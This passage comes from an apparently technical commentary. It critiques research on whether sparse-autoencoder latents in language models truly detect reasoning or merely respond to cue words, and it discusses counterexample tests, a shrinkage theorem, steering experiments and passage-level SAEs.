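| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that inserting words into ordinary text raises activations to the level of real reasoning. That is true of the mean, which a few very active latents can dominate. The median rises only 36% of the way from ordinary text to reasoning. These figures come from the configuration with the fewest token-driven latents, so the gap may be smaller in the others.

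A better comparison would use ordinary text with three unrelated words inserted in the same places. Placing words at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of the latents in the configuration the researchers checked. Mei and Ma found that even an irrelevant opening can change which latents activate later. Inserting another candidate latent's top words would show how much of the effect depends on the particular words.

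### Writing counterexamples

Ma and colleagues tested the context-dependent latents with counterexamples written by Gemini 3 Pro, a language model. They gave Gemini each latent's top words and some of the reasoning that activates it, with the activation at each token. Gemini proposed what the latent might detect, then wrote five non-reasoning texts that should activate it and five paraphrases of its top reasoning examples that should not. An earlier version of the study used new reasoning text instead of paraphrases. Paraphrases are better because the original is known to activate the latent.

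The thresholds depend on M, the latent's highest activation on the reasoning texts. An ordinary text counts as a false positive if its activation exceeds 0.5M, and a paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation is below 0.05M. If M is 1,000, these thresholds are 500 and 50, and activations between them count as neither. Such strict thresholds make it less likely that a paraphrase counts as a counterexample just because the latent narrowly missed a cutoff.

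The search runs for up to ten rounds and stops early once it has three false positives and three false negatives. Gemini then reviews the evidence and classifies the latent as a genuine reasoning latent or not. It tested up to 20 latents per configuration, 248 in total, and rejected them all, 236 with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 latents tested in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

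In one of the top examples for latent 1430, at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the writer subtracts 5 from both sides of an equation. In another, the writer plans a short explanation of how companies use language-processing software. Both look like reasoning, but Gemini's proposed explanation was that the latent responds to words such as "cube", "rectangle" and "samples", and to adverbs such as "accurately".

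To test this, Gemini wrote a passage that describes a sculpture with "a large cube resting on a wide rectangle" and tells visitors to stand on the left to view the samples accurately. The passage contains no problem-solving, but it activated the latent strongly enough to count as a false positive. A second passage by Gemini, about cutting a pie into twelve equal pieces, suggests halving the pie and then quartering it. This passage does contain reasoning about a problem, but the latent's activation was below 5% of its maximum.

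The two passages are good evidence against the label "reasoning", but they don't establish that Gemini's replacement label is right. The sculpture text contains many of the proposed trigger words, so it's unclear which of them mattered. As printed, it also has double asterisks (markup for bold type) around those words, and one of the latent's top examples has asterisks around "both". If the model saw this markup, the latent might be responding to it. A tester could remove the asterisks first, then replace "cube", "rectangle" and the other words one at a time.

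Latent 4010 can be explained more simply as a response to wording. Its activation on "First, I need to" was about 677 whether the writer was planning a calculation or about to wipe a table.

Some of the other counterexamples are questionable. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, but in one text for latent 4510 that supposedly contains no reasoning, a narrator hiding from guards plans to reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a knife. A latent for planning should activate on that text. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. The top examples for latent 491 contain plans for answering a question, but one paraphrase only states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. That paraphrase has no planning, so a latent for planning should not activate on it. The procedure measures the latent's activation on every text but doesn't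 separately check whether the text contains reasoning.

### Why an SAE might prefer cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why SAEs might learn the cues that accompany reasoning more easily than the reasoning itself. They represent the model's activity on reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g

The direction v stands for a cue that is always present with strength a. The random vector g stands for content that varies from text to text. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets the overall size of this content.

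An idealised SAE has one latent for each of the k directions, all at right angles to one another. It chooses the activations that minimise

squared reconstruction error + λ × total size of the activations

A larger λ means a stronger penalty on activation. Because the directions are at right angles, the SAE can choose each activation separately. The best choice is to shrink each component of h by λ/2, and to set it to zero if it is smaller than that. (The idealised SAE allows negative activations, so "smaller" refers to size without the sign.)

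Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, so λ/2 is 0.25. The cue's strength is all in one direction, so its activation is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The varied part's strength is spread across many directions. With 16 directions, the typical component is 1/√16 = 0.25, and about 32% of components have a magnitude above 0.25 and stay nonzero. With 64, the typical component is 1/√64 = 0.125, and only about 5% stay nonzero.

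The theorem puts an upper limit on how much of the varied part the SAE recovers, measured as a share of its average squared length:

share recovered ≤ √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k−1) / (2b)

Here u is the shrinkage divided by the typical size of a component. In the example, 16 directions give u = 0.5 × 4/2 = 1 and a limit of about 0.48. With 64 directions, u = 2 and the limit is about 0.05. The exact formula in the proof gives lower shares, 0.15 and 0.01. By the same measure, the SAE keeps 0.75² = 0.56 of the cue in both cases.

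Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. If the SAE keeps 10 latents and the varied part is spread over 10,000 directions, it can recover at most about 2% of that part on average.

The argument depends heavily on assuming that the varied content is spread evenly. If each text instead used only one of the 64 directions, with a strength of 1, the SAE would give that direction an activation of 0.75, just as it does for the cue. Researchers use SAEs because they expect a model's activity to look more like this, with a few strong concepts in each text. If a model had one stable direction for backtracking, it would play the same role in the theorem as the cue, and the SAE would keep it. The theorem shows how an SAE could lose reasoning that is spread thinly over many directions, but it doesn't show that models represent reasoning this way.

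### How common the counterexamples are

Three false positives and three false negatives show that a latent isn't a perfect detector of reasoning, but they don't show how often it is wrong, because Gemini searches for failures and stops when it has found enough.

Even a fairly good latent could fail this test. In ten rounds, Gemini can write 50 ordinary texts and 50 paraphrases. If the latent has a 90% chance of responding correctly to each text, and the results are independent, the chance of at least three failures in a given set of 50 is about 89%. The chance of at least three failures in both sets is about 79%.

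Gemini usually found its counterexamples much faster than that. The search ended after one round for 31% of latents and within two rounds for 75%. (These figures cover 153 latents instead of 248, perhaps because they come from an earlier version of the study.) A latent that was wrong 10% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of producing three failures of each kind within two rounds. If half of Gemini's texts succeeded as counterexamples, about 25% of searches would end after one round and 89% within two, which is much closer to the reported figures. So most of the latents probably failed on a large share of the texts that Gemini wrote.

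That failure rate is still measured on texts designed to fool the latent. Someone who wants to use a latent to flag reasoning in ordinary documents needs to know how often it fails on a random sample of those documents. A latent that responds to "First, I need to" might be useful for that purpose, even though it is easy to fool and its label should name the phrase.

### Whether other latents would pass

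As a control, Ma and colleagues could have run the same search on latents with widely accepted labels, such as a particular landmark or programming language, but they report no such control in the paper or its appendices. The failure of all 248 candidates would count strongly against reasoning latents in particular if the control latents usually passed. If the control latents usually failed too, the test would be too severe to distinguish a bad label from an ordinary one.

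Earlier results suggest that many ordinary latents would have trouble. Tian and colleagues found that latents sometimes stayed off for passages resembling their examples, and Liu and colleagues found that latents often activated on text just outside what their labels described. Neither study used the thresholds of 0.5M and 0.05M, so ordinary latents could do better in a control than these results suggest.

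The criteria are also strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A latent has to respond to reasoning on many subjects and in any style, so one that detects only backtracking, or only reasoning in the first person, would fail. Either could still be a useful discovery with a narrower label. Templeton and colleagues never claimed that Claude's code-error latent covered every kind of error, and it would probably fail an equally strict test for "errors in code". But the strictness is reasonable when the label is just "reasoning", since that label isn't limited to a particular style or subject.

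Another objection is that the tests measure how latents respond when a model reads reasoning. Many of the excerpts came from other models, and a model can read a solution without working it out. A latent could help a model solve problems but stay inactive while it reads a paraphrased solution. The tests are therefore more direct evidence against the label "text that contains reasoning" than against the claim that a latent contributes to the model's own reasoning.

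Ma and colleagues steered only three latents, all in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, at the same relative strength that Galichin and colleagues had used. They tested them on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Condition | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| steering with latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| steering with latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
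| steering with latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |

They describe the changes as minimal or as degradations, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. The lower score is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may have damaged the model's ability to give a valid answer. Such damage would reveal little about whether the latent is involved in reasoning.

Ma and colleagues argue that even an improvement from steering would not show that a latent represents reasoning. They cite earlier work in which making a model continue with the word "wait" substantially raised its accuracy on competition mathematics, so steering a latent for that word might help in the same way. This is a plausible explanation for some of the gains that Galichin and colleagues found. But longer reasoning can't explain the gain from their most successful latent, 61104, which made the model's reasoning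 slightly shorter on all three benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but chose their candidates by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so it is also unclear whether they tested any of the 46 latents that Galichin and colleagues had selected. They limit their conclusions to single latents chosen by comparing activations. Their tests would not rule out that a latent responds to both a cue and some part of the reasoning, or that the relevant information is spread across many latents.

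### Testing latents for whole passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Beyond Token Scale*. They agree that latents in ordinary SAEs often follow cue words, and propose a different kind of SAE that averages a model's activity over a passage and gives each latent one activation for the whole passage. They trained these SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using passages of 32 to 512 tokens.

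The researchers tested five kinds of reasoning separately: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, working from an assumption, and extending a pattern. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages. The researchers used 400 to choose a latent and kept 100 for testing. They set the threshold for counting a latent as on so that no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary documents exceeded it.

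The language model then rewrote each of the 100 test passages twice, once keeping the reasoning but removing the cue words, and once keeping cue words but removing the reasoning. In the paper's examples, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word without backtracking. A blind review rejected failed rewrites before the researchers measured any activations. The researchers fixed the latents, thresholds and number of passages in advance, so the results are failure rates, which Gemini's search could not provide.

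For backtracking, the best passage-level latent detected 66% of the passages without cue words. The latents from two token-level SAEs each detected less than 5%. The token-level results support Ma and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary SAEs, but the passage-level result suggests that a latent can detect one kind of reasoning even when the wording changes.

The results across all five kinds of reasoning are weaker. The overall score averages the share of cue-free passages that a latent detects and the share of cue-only passages that it ignores. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of a passage-level SAE scored 59.2–64.0%. A latent that never activated would score 50%, because it would detect none of the first group and ignore all of the second. The passage-level SAEs beat that baseline by only 9 to 14 percentage points.

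The test also favours the new SAEs. The researchers chose which cue words to remove or keep partly from the words that activated the token-level latents. The passage-level latents may depend on other words, which the rewrites didn't control in the same way. Wang and colleagues say they chose this design because they want to find reasoning that lacks the usual cue words, which is a sensible goal for a search tool.

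A latent for "something goes wrong" could also pass both backtracking tests, because the cue-free passages still describe an obstacle and a change of plan, and the cue-only passages discard the original events. A further test could use a passage in which the route is blocked, but the travellers wait for it to reopen and then continue as planned. This passage should activate a latent for "something goes wrong" but not a latent for backtracking.
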